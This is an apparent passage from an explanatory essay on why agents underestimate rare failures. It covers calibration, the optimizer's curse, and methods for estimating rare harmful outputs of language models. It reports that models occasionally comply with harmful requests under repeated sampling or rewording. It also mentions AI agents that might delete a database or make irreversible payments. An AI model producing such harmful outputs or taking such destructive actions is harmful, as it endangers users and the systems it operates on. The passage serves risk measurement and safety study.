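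Ord and colleagues argue that if a risk is estimated at one in a billion, a flaw in the reasoning behind the estimate probably means the risk is higher, because nearly every other value it could have is higher. They agree that for middling probabilities, a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower. They also say the argument doesn't forbid everything that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They apply the argument to their own paper as well, saying that someone who thinks it 90 percent likely to be wrong should still raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

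The formula is easier to use on everyday actions than on colliders, because people can observe how often they misread a situation and what happens when they do. Suppose the agent in the running example estimates a failure rate of 0.05 percent, but has a 1 percent chance of having misread the situation, in which case the action fails 20 percent of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.25%.

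The action then loses about 15 dollars on average, instead of gaining the 5 the agent expected. Making the action safer in the situation the agent has in mind would not be enough, because misreadings alone cause failure 0.2 percent of the time, twice the break-even rate. To break even, the agent has to read the situation correctly about 99.75 percent of the time, or 99.95 percent if a misreading always leads to failure. Grigorev's agent was close to the second case, since almost all the risk lay in the chance that the servers were not duplicates.

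The same doubt hardly affects an ordinary bet. If the agent estimates a 25 percent failure rate on the 10-dollar bet, but has a 1 percent chance of a misreading that makes failure certain, the overall failure rate is 25.75 percent and the average gain falls from 5 dollars to 4.85.

Experience can remove some of this risk if the misreading persists from one try to the next. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the agent is wrong about the action in general, so that every try has a 20 percent chance of failing. Ten successes in a row would reduce the chance that the agent is wrong to about 0.1 percent and the overall failure rate to about 0.07 percent, which is below break-even. But if the agent has a fresh 1 percent chance of misreading each new situation, earlier successes don't show that it has read the next one correctly. The failure rate then stays at 0.25 percent, and the agent will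 succeed about 400 times on average before its first failure.

### Calibration scores

If an agent cannot measure its failure rate directly, it could at least check whether its stated probabilities have been right in the past. The usual score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, one groups the predictions by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between that probability and how often the event happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

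ECE = Σ (nᵢ/N) × |stated probabilityᵢ − observed frequencyᵢ|,

where nᵢ is the number of predictions in group i and N is the total. The agent in the running example always states a 99.95 percent chance of success and succeeds 99.8 percent of the time, so it has one group and an ECE of 0.0015. A perfect score is zero, and the umbrella forecaster described earlier, whose errors did no harm at all, scores 0.2. Anyone comparing the two scores would trust the wrong one. The agent would look even better if it also made other kinds of predictions. If near-certain actions were a tenth of its predictions and it were perfectly calibrated on the rest, its ECE would be 0.00015.

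Measuring an ECE this small has the same sampling problem as measuring the failure rate. In a test of 1,000 actions, the losing agent has a 41 percent chance of failing at most once. Its measured ECE would then be 0.0005, because failure rates of 0 and 0.1 percent are both 0.05 percentage points from the rate it predicted. A perfectly calibrated agent that states the same confidence would get this score 91 percent of the time.

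Hu and Wu designed a score, the calibration decision loss, that measures how much miscalibration harms decisions. For a particular decision, they calculate how much more the agent would have earned on average if it had used the observed frequencies instead of its stated probabilities. The score is the largest such amount over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes it as what an agent loses by trusting a miscalibrated forecaster.

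Hu and Wu prove that this loss is at least the square of the ECE and, as mentioned earlier, at most twice the ECE. It is often much smaller than the ECE. In one of their examples, forecasts are spread evenly over many values and all miss by the same amount. With 10,000 forecasts over 100 values, each off by 10 percentage points, the ECE is 0.1. But someone who acts whenever the forecast is above 50 percent loses at most about 0.02 per forecast, because a 10-point error can change the choice only when the forecast is within 10 points of the threshold. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also describes ECE as only a loose upper limit on the loss.

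For near-certain, small-gain actions, the decision loss also looks reassuringly small. The payoffs in the running example run from a loss of 9,990 dollars to a gain of 10, a range of 10,000 dollars. The agent loses 10 dollars per action compared with declining, which is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst possible decision for this agent would lose it about 0.0015. Hu and Wu scale the payoffs only to make different decisions comparable, so the score is correct, but a reader has to convert it back to dollars. The gain from a success is also only 0.001 on this scale, so a score of 0.001 means the agent loses as much on average as it hoped to gain from each success.

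Someone who knows a limit on how miscalibrated a forecaster may be could demand more confidence before acting. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, work out how much more by looking for the confidence threshold that minimises worst-case regret, where regret is how much better some other threshold would have done. They assume nothing about the forecaster except the limit on its errors.

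In the running example, the ordinary threshold for acting is a 99.9 percent chance of success. Rothblum and Yona's result shows how this threshold changes when every stated probability may be wrong by up to a given limit. If the limit is 0.1 percentage points or less, the threshold stays at 99.9 percent. If the limit is 0.15 points, the threshold rises to 99.95 percent. When the agent states 99.95 percent, the true success rate could be as low as 99.8 percent, in which case acting loses 10 dollars on average, or as high as 100 percent, in which case declining forgoes 10 dollars. The threshold lies there because these two possible regrets are equal. The rule is to act only above the threshold, so an agent that states 99.95 percent would decline. If the limit is 0.2 points or more, the threshold reaches 100 percent and the agent should never act.

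The ECE is an average, so if the person knows only a limit on it, the errors could all be in the predictions that matter. The person would then never act if the limit were noticeably above 0.1 percentage points. The 10-dollar bet, with its threshold of 50 percent, needs no adjustment in any of these cases.

Rothblum and Yona tested their adjustment on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a model that predicted who would die within six months. The adjustment improved decisions when the model had little training data, and for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, for whom the model was badly calibrated. But when the model had plenty of data and the assumed error was too large, the adjustment lost much of the model's benefit. An agent deciding on near-certain actions would therefore need a limit on its error that is accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point,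 which would take a very long record to establish. Without that limit, the method mostly results in never acting, which forgoes 5 dollars each time if the agent's estimate was right.

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) identifies conditions under which a forecast needs no adjustment. If a decision has m possible actions and the forecaster passes m particular checks, the best cautious policy is to trust the forecast. When the choice is between acting and declining, the checks are whether the stated probabilities are right on average where the agent acts, and whether they are right on average where it declines. These checks are much less demanding than full calibration. But the agent in the running example fails the first check by only 0.15 percentage points, and someone tracking the outcomes would typically need about 2,000 actions to notice.

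### Measuring rare failures of language models

Unlike an insurer, who has to wait for fires to happen, a developer can run the same language model on the same input thousands of times. Several research groups have used repeated runs to estimate how often models produce rare harmful outputs, with methods that need far fewer runs than counting failures directly.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict from a small test how bad the worst case would be after release, when a model receives far more queries. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model would respond with a particular harmful output, then converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.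 So they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, from 100 to 1,000 queries, it was that close 72 percent of the time. Their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter because they give developers a false sense of security. The researchers did not study what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions, and they note that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test.

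A forecast that is within a factor of ten of the true rate is useful for deciding which risks to investigate, but it is not accurate enough to decide whether to take the action in the running example. If the forecast is 0.05 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.5 percent, and the average result could range from a gain of $9.50 to a loss of $40.

Importance sampling is a more direct approach. Researchers sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and correct for this by giving each failure less weight. Suppose the original model fails in a certain way once in 10,000 runs and the altered one does so once in 10. Each failure of the altered model then counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 runs, the altered model would fail about 50 times, which counts as 0.05 failures, or a rate of one in 10,000. The original model would probably produce no failures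 in 500 runs.

Real alterations make some failures much more likely and others hardly more likely. If the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that is common in the original, the estimate will usually be too low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless matched the results of plain counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The study covered five openly available models and 313 harmful requests. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most likely response. When 10,000 responses were sampled for each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of them.

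Even the counts Angell and colleagues used for comparison were uncertain. If 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, the estimate is 0.1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. In the running example, that interval runs from a 5-dollar gain to an 8-dollar loss. They also used another language model to judge which responses were harmful. If such a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, its mistakes alone add 0.1 percentage points to the measured rate.

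A larger problem is that the rates were very sensitive to wording. The researchers had a language model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to trick the model being tested. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 in the riskiest version. Picking the worst of 25 versions exaggerates the typical change, but an agent in use constantly encounters new wordings. A precise estimate for one input may be a poor guide to the next, so Angell and colleagues recommend estimating the risk over many inputs. They show that this predicts the worst cases among unseen rewordings fairly well.

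Newer methods reach much rarer events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model to make the event more likely, without needing any examples of the event to start from. They were motivated by agents that might delete a database or make an irreversible payment, but they tested accuracy on events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as whether certain words appear in a small model's output. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples after training gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95 percent of runs, on average. Even including training, this was over 800 times more efficient than plain counting. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead and keep shifting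 effort towards half-finished outputs that seem to be heading for the rare event.

The best method for estimating a very low failure rate depends partly on which errors matter more. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on very small models and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often failed to find the event and returned an estimate of exactly zero, while another tended to overestimate. The overestimating method could score better than a less biased one when underestimates were penalized heavily, but scored worse when both errors were treated alike. For near-certain, small-gain actions, underestimates should be penalized more heavily because they can do far more harm.

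At the failure rates in the running example, a developer may not need any of these methods. About 16,000 runs on a fixed input would measure a rate of 0.1 percent to within about a quarter of its value, which is practical if each run is short. Choosing inputs that resemble the ones on which the agent will fail is harder. Thousands of test runs on a laptop that had the configuration file Grigorev was missing would have shown no failures like his, and anyone who thought to test without the file would probably have copied it over instead.

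## How choosing among options selects underestimated risks

An agent that chooses the safest-looking actions will choose too many whose failure rates it has underestimated, even if its errors cancel out over all the actions it considers. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They assumed unbiased estimates, meaning that each would be right on average if someone assessed the same option many times. Even then, a person who always picks the option with the highest estimated value gets less than that estimate on average.

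Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Someone estimates each option's value, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, because it is the one with the highest error. The figure is 0.56 for two options and 1.54 for ten.

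*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that covers options of any value. Let μ stand for true values and V for estimates, let k be the option the person chooses, and let m be the one that is really best. Then

V_k − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_m.

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because m has the highest true value. The estimate of m is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero and the overestimate on the left averages at least zero. That average is positive whenever there is some chance of choosing the wrong option.

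The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, they originally reported an overestimate of 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 after finding an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Their figure of 0.85 for equal options was correct.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate. The option with the highest estimate is usually still the best choice if all the estimates are equally noisy. But an agent considering a near-certain, small-gain action can also decline, which is worth exactly zero and needs no estimate. Overestimating the action's value by a few dollars can make a losing action look better than declining. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes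 the version of the problem that fits this case, in which someone accepts any option whose estimate is above a threshold.

### One hundred candidate actions

Suppose an agent considers 100 actions, each with the payoffs of the running example. Twenty are good, with a failure rate of 0.05 percent, and 80 are bad, with a rate of 0.2 percent. The agent judges each action correctly 75 percent of the time and accepts the ones it judges good.

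| | Accepts | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| 20 good actions | 15 | 5 |
| 80 bad actions | 20 | 60 |

The agent accepts 35 actions and expects 5 dollars from each. The 15 good ones earn 5 dollars on average, but the 20 bad ones lose 10, so the agent loses an average of about 3.60 dollars per action. It is unlikely to notice, because there is a 95 percent chance that all 35 actions succeed.

Part of this loss comes from the large number of bad actions. If half the candidates were good, the agent's mistakes would cancel out over the whole pool, and it would judge 50 good and 50 bad, the correct totals. But the accepted actions would still earn only 1.25 dollars each instead of 5.

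Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which here is the share of good actions among all candidates. They call this "disciplined skepticism". By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted action is really good is

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 43%.

The average failure rate among accepted actions is therefore 0.43 × 0.05% + 0.57 × 0.2%, or about 0.136 percent. This exceeds the break-even rate of 0.1 percent, so the agent should decline all 35, even though 15 are worth taking, because it can't tell which. Accepting would be worthwhile only if the agent judged correctly at least 89 percent of the time, or if at least 40 percent of the candidates were good.

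When the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the same correction becomes a weighted average, a method called shrinkage:

corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average, where α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²).

Here σ_error is the spread of the errors and σ_true is the spread of the true values. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, tested the formula on imaginary charities whose true effects had a spread of 100 lives. Half were well understood, with errors that had a spread of 50 lives, and half were poorly understood, with a spread of 200. The highest raw estimate belonged to a poorly understood charity 93 percent of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. The formula multiplies the well-understood estimates by 0.8 and the poorly understood ones by 0.2. After this adjustment, about 75 percent of the choices between the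 two groups' leading charities were right.

An agent that ranks actions by their record also tends to select underestimated risks. A bad action usually has a perfect record after 100 tries but rarely after 1,000, so the actions at the top of the list tend to be those with the fewest tries. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes a similar effect in hiring and admissions, where a fixed bar on raw scores lets in too many people from whichever group has the noisier scores, and an evaluator who applies the Bayesian correction reverses the effect.

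### Searching harder

An agent that wants more profit will look for more actions to take. If the new candidates are as good as the old ones, the average loss per accepted action stays the same and only the total loss grows. But the good candidates may be the easiest to find, which would make later ones worse. Suppose the agent looks at another 100 candidates and they are all bad. It accepts 25 of them, so it has now accepted 60 actions, of which 45 are bad. The average loss rises from about 3.60 to 6.25 dollars per action, and the total loss from 125 to 375 dollars.

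Reconsidering declined actions can have the same effect. If the agent reassesses each declined action up to twice and accepts it as soon as one assessment is favorable, a bad action has three chances to be accepted. With independent assessments, the agent accepts 58 percent of the bad actions instead of 25 percent, and the average loss is about 5.50 dollars.

Picking only the candidate with the highest estimate also favors overestimates, and the winner's error tends to grow with the number of candidates. With 30 equal options, the winning estimate is about two standard deviations too high, according to a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Automated search makes it easy to try that many. In *SAGE* (2026), AI agents guide a search for better prompts (the instructions given to a language model), and the system keeps the versions that test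 best. The successive winners' measured gains add up to 29.4 percent, but this figure is too high, according to the paper. It needs a substantial correction because the measurement noise was larger than the real differences between versions.

Competition can select underestimated risks even if each agent considers only one action. When several insurers quote for the same policy, the customer will usually take the cheapest quote, which tends to come from the insurer that has underestimated the risk most. If three insurers make unbiased estimates of the expected claims, with a standard deviation of 2 dollars, the lowest estimate will be about 1.70 dollars too low on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Decision System Engineering* cites classroom auctions of a jar worth 8 dollars in which the winning bid averaged 10.01 dollars. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while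 groups of three or four made some. Bidders who understand the problem can allow for it by bidding less, and insurers can do so by charging more.

### Stricter limits on estimated risk

Accepting only actions with a very low estimated failure rate may not protect an agent from underestimating risk. Kettunen and Salo (2017), in *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection*, studied organisations that choose a set of projects subject to a limit on risk, such as requiring that the set's total value fall below a given level no more than 5 percent of the time. They found that a tighter limit reduces the actual risk but can reduce the estimated risk even more, so the organisation underestimates its risk by a wider margin.

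In the running example, suppose the agent tests each of the 100 candidate actions 1,000 times in a setting where failures do no harm. Dividing failures by tries gives an unbiased estimate of each action's failure rate.

| The agent accepts actions with | Number accepted | Estimated failure rate | True failure rate | Expected result per action | True average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one failure | 51 | 0.055% | 0.146% | 4.50 dollars | −4.60 dollars |
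| No failures | 23 | 0% | 0.121% | 10 dollars | −2.10 dollars |

The stricter rule cuts the loss by more than half, but the accepted actions still lose money. It also widens the gap between the agent's expected and actual results, from about 9 dollars to 12.

### How much selection matters in practice

Public works regularly cost more than planned. *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013) argues that selection alone is enough to produce overruns, because decision-makers favour projects whose costs have been underestimated. The more common explanation is that planners are too optimistic or misstate the costs to win approval. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, tried to separate the two causes in 5,610 decisions about transport projects, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. They attributed only about 24 percent of the 2.77 billion dollar total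 overrun to estimates that were too low across the board, and the rest to selection.

Nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost, so this split depends on a statistical model. If the model is roughly right, training planners to be less optimistic, or penalising them for overruns, would remove only a small part of the problem. Similarly, an agent that had corrected its general overconfidence would still be overconfident about the actions it picks.

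### Where the prior comes from

The Bayesian correction requires an estimate of how common bad actions are. An agent that wrongly assumes half the candidates are good will accept the 35 actions and lose 125 dollars in total. If half are good but the agent assumes only a fifth are, it will decline 50 actions that would have earned about 62 dollars in total.

An agent could try to estimate the share of good candidates from how many it accepts. If its judgements are right 75 percent of the time, it would accept about 35 of 100 candidates when 20 are good, and about 45 when 40 are good. But an agent that is right only 65 percent of the time would also accept about 35 if none were good. titotal raises the same difficulty for charities, where the spread of the estimates mixes real differences with errors, and separating them takes reliable data on how past estimates turned out.

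Muehlhauser calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward", but one of his readers replied that the right prior wasn't obvious. Ben-Haim makes the same objection and prefers the option that can tolerate the largest errors, which is close to the worst-case rules discussed later. The fullest criticism is Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former analyst at GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. The analyst accepts that the Bayesian correction may work very well for someone with plenty of data on past estimates and results, but argues that most philanthropy has no such data and that inventing a prior doesn't help, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution."

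In the forum debate that followed in 2019, defenders replied that every way of choosing, including intuition, is subject to the curse, so it gives no reason to abandon calculation. One critic answered that the proof behind the correction works for any prior, including a wrong one, and so guarantees nothing about real results. In a numerical version of the critic's coin example, an agent wants to pick the coin that lands heads most often. It knows that one coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Eight others are fair, but the agent treats every rate of heads as equally likely for each of them and flips each one twice. Any coin that lands heads both times gets a corrected estimate of 75 percent and beats the known one, and there is a 90 percent chance that at least one will. The agent therefore picks the best coin 10 percent of the time, which is worse than picking one of the nine at random.

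A defender of the correction replied that this only shows the prior was bad, and that any reasoning fails if it starts from false beliefs. That is true, but an agent with a vague prior about unfamiliar actions can apply the correction properly and still favour those whose risks it happened to underestimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that people's priors are generally vaguer than they should be, so some of the bias usually remains.

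The correction is most convincing when the prior comes from a long record of similar decisions. Meta runs many controlled experiments on its products and launches the changes that do well. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian methods may be especially sensitive to the prior after this kind of selection, so they adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. In a later version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that this reduced the bias more than existing methods did, even when many of the model's assumptions were wrong. An insurer or a company running millions of similar software tasks could build a prior from its own records. GiveWell has less evidence to draw on. According to titotal, it makes no general correction for the winner's curse, but it multiplies its estimate for deworming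 programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from one experiment.

Smith and Winkler point out that if two estimates are always too high or too low by the same amount, the errors don't affect which option looks better, and the average overestimate disappears. Someone who ignores shared errors will therefore correct too much. But shared errors don't cancel when the alternative is to decline, because the estimate for declining doesn't contain them. If one false assumption makes all 100 candidates look safe, the agent will accept all 100.

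A second, independent set of estimates avoids the need for a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if someone chooses an option using the first set and values it using the second, the overestimate disappears on average, because the luck that favored the option in the first set doesn't affect the second. The agent that accepted 23 actions with perfect records could test each of them another 1,000 times. It would see about 28 failures in 23,000 tests, or 0.12 percent, and learn that the group as a whole loses money. If it then kept only the actions that had passed both rounds, it would need a third set of tests to estimate their value.

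## Why learning from experience discounts rare losses

People who read about a rare loss tend to overweight it, meaning they act as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about it from their own results tend to underweight it. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. Agents mostly learn about near-certain, small-gain actions by taking them, so they are likely to underweight the loss.

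*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the gap with a childhood vaccine. Parents who look it up read that about one child in 14,000 will have a seizure. Their doctor knows the same figure but has probably never seen a case, and may find the parents' worry hard to understand. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) calculates that for another vaccine, with a seizure rate of 2 in 10,000, a doctor would have to give 3,466 doses to have an even chance of seeing a seizure.

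### Small samples and recent results

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each gamble. Clicking a button showed a payoff drawn at random from its gamble, and these students could click as often as they liked, for free, before choosing which gamble to play for money.

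One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Compared with the certain loss, the gamble leaves a person 3 points better off nine times in ten and 29 points worse off the tenth time. Its break-even failure rate is 3/32, or about 9.4 percent, slightly below its true rate of 10 percent, so the certain loss is the better choice on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who sampled. Across all six problems in the experiment, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience underweight rare outcomes.

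One cause was that the students sampled very little, clicking a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. In a small sample, a rare outcome is more likely to turn up too seldom than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a loss, about 392 will see fewer than the expected two losses, and 323 will see more. In the experiment, 78 percent of the students who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss too seldom took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

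The students also relied more on their later draws. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half and used the average payoffs in each half to predict the final choice. The averages from the later half correctly predicted 75 percent of choices, compared with 59 percent for the earlier half. A rare loss is unlikely to be among the latest results, so someone who relies on those will underweight it even with a long record.

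Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. They are responding to an objection, which they attribute to Fox and Hadar, that the students may have reasoned properly from unrepresentative samples. An experiment with much more feedback supports them. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, had students make 288 choices and showed them the results of both options every time. When students chose between a certain loss of 4 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 40, which have the same average loss, they took the gamble 79 percent of the time in the second half of the session. By then they had seen its results dozens of times, so unrepresentative samples can explain little of this.

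Mason and colleagues roughly reproduced these choices with a model in which people recall three past outcomes at random and pick the option with the better average. Three outcomes of this gamble include no loss 73 percent of the time. If the action in the running example fails 0.2 percent of the time, three of its outcomes include no failure 99.4 percent of the time.

The worst outcomes are easier to remember, which partly offsets the underweighting. In another group, the rare outcome was winning nothing instead of 40 points, which was disappointing but not the worst result in the experiment. Those students chose the gamble over a certain 36 points 91 percent of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than the students who risked losing 40. A disaster may therefore influence people's choices more than an ordinary setback does, but only if they have already seen it happen.

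Later research found smaller gaps than the 2004 experiment. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined many studies. According to Hertwig and Wulff, the gap in studies with free sampling averaged 18.7 percentage points when people chose between a risky and a safe option, and 7 points when both options were risky. For events with a probability of 5 percent or less, it averaged 13.3 points.

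Telling people the odds may not stop them from discounting rare losses. Hertwig and Wulff report that a warning influences people more before a series of safe experiences than after it, and that experience often overrides a description. In one analysis of 14 well-known quirks in how people choose between described gambles, most disappeared or reversed after a few rounds of feedback.

### Language models that learn from results

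Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) ran a similar experiment on language models and people in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*. In one task, participants chose 100 times between zero for certain and a gamble that paid 1 point with probability 0.9 and lost 10 points otherwise. They didn't know the odds, but after each round they saw what both options had paid. The gamble is a mild version of a near-certain, small-gain action. It fails 10 percent of the time and would break even at a failure rate of 1/11, about 9.1 percent, so it loses 0.1 points per round on average.

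A second task reversed the signs, so the gamble usually lost 1 point, occasionally won 10, and was worth taking on average. The models received their past results either as earlier messages in a chat or as a full list in every prompt.

| | Took the losing gamble with a rare loss | Took the winning gamble with a rare gain |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% |
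| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% |

A taste for risk can't explain the results in both columns, because most participants avoided the gamble when the rare outcome was good. They mostly chose the option that usually paid more.

Luck could explain some of these mistakes, because after only 100 rounds, a participant who averaged all the results would have found the losing gamble ahead about 45 percent of the time. But the models chose it 74 to 90 percent of the time, and their choices did not follow the averages even when they had the full list of results.

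The models mostly reacted to the last round. Right after the gamble lost 10 points, they usually switched to the safe option, but by the second round after the loss this reaction had almost vanished. The rule "pick whichever option paid more last time" matched 78 to 91 percent of the models' choices across four tasks, compared with 67 percent of people's. An agent that always follows this rule takes the gamble 90 percent of the time, even though it loses points on average, because the gamble pays more than zero in 90 percent of rounds. In the running example, the agent would take the action 99.8 percent of the time at a failure rate of 0.2 percent, even if a failure cost a million dollars.

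People were least sensitive to a loss three rounds after it happened and became more sensitive again later. Those who had just chosen the safe option switched to the gamble 58 percent of the time after seeing it lose 10 points, compared with 48 percent after seeing it win. Horowitz and Plonsky think people were looking for patterns in the results, which were random.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were small, cheap models from 2024, and newer models can do much better on related problems. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles, posed both as gains and as losses. They either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs of each option, then compared the models' choices with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff.

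The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the imaginary agent, where 1 is a perfect match. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, which answer without long reasoning, the correlation was below 0.5. When lists of payoffs replaced the stated odds, the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro changed somewhat more, while the conversational models moved much further from the best choices. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the gap between the two groups, although most of the open reasoning models also made noticeably worse choices when given lists.

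So a loss doesn't have to stop affecting a language model's choices after two rounds. But Ge and colleagues gave each model a finished list of results and asked for a single choice, which is easier than learning over many rounds. The rarest outcome in their gambles had a probability of 10 percent, and none of the gambles combined a small gain with a large loss. The conversational models' errors also don't clearly match those in the earlier experiment. When Ge and colleagues fitted a standard model of choice to the decisions made from lists, most of the conversational models appeared to overweight small probabilities. They advise caution about such fits, but a language model can choose badly from past results without ignoring rare losses.

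Better reasoning also can't make up for failures that are missing from the record. If an action fails 0.2 percent of the time, a list of 100 results usually contains only successes. A model that perfectly maximised its expected payoff on that evidence alone would take the action.

### Stated odds and probability distortion

Some language models may underweight rare events even when given the odds. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models a betting game with ten red or blue boxes, one of which hid a coin. The models saw the number of boxes of each colour, guessed the colour of the box with the coin and staked between 5 and 95 percent of their points. Li and colleagues estimated from these choices that all five models overestimated the chances of likely events and underestimated those of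 unlikely ones. The distortion was stronger than in the 120 people who played the same game.

That habit would be dangerous in an agent facing a 0.2 percent failure rate, but the evidence for it is indirect. The best strategy in this game is always to bet on the more common colour, and the models nearly always did. A model that understood the odds perfectly would make the same choices, so the estimated distortion may partly reflect good play. The least likely colour also had a 10 percent chance, so the results are weak evidence about chances a hundred times smaller.

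The same five models did well in a game in which preferring quick gains led to worse results. They drew cards from four decks over 80 rounds, without knowing the payoffs. Two decks gave large immediate rewards but had occasional penalties that made them worse in the long run. All five models avoided those decks more successfully than people did, and four reacted more strongly to penalties. These models were larger than the ones Horowitz and Plonsky tested. The penalties were also common enough for the models to learn from them within 80 rounds, unlike failures that occur 0.2 percent of the time.

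### The hot stove effect

Learning from experience can also make an agent too cautious. A cat that has sat on a hot stove may never go near a stove again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect and showed that it doesn't require any special fear of risk. An agent that repeats what has worked and avoids what hasn't eventually corrects its overestimates because it keeps testing those actions, but its underestimates remain because it stops testing the actions it underrates.

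Suppose the action in the running example fails 0.05 percent of the time, which makes it worth taking. An agent that sees only the results of its own actions gives it up as soon as its average result falls below zero. A single failure in the first 999 tries is enough, and the chance of at least one is 39 percent. The agent then never takes the action again, so it never learns that the action would have earned an average of 5 dollars per try.

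The bias persists even if the agent keeps trying the action after a bad start, but less often. Denrell (2024) gives an example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* with normally distributed payoffs that average zero. A learner takes two draws, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The extra draws are expected to shrink an early average of +1 to about 0.17, but an early average of −1 only to about −0.67. As a result, 58.7 percent of learners end up with an estimate below zero. Denrell shows that the bias fades as the number of draws grows.

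The evidence on language models is mixed. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had models delegate work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. The models usually settled on one agent within a few rounds and kept it to the end, and in many runs it was the worse one. Training may make this more common. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on repeated choices earned more than before training, but more often abandoned the best option permanently.

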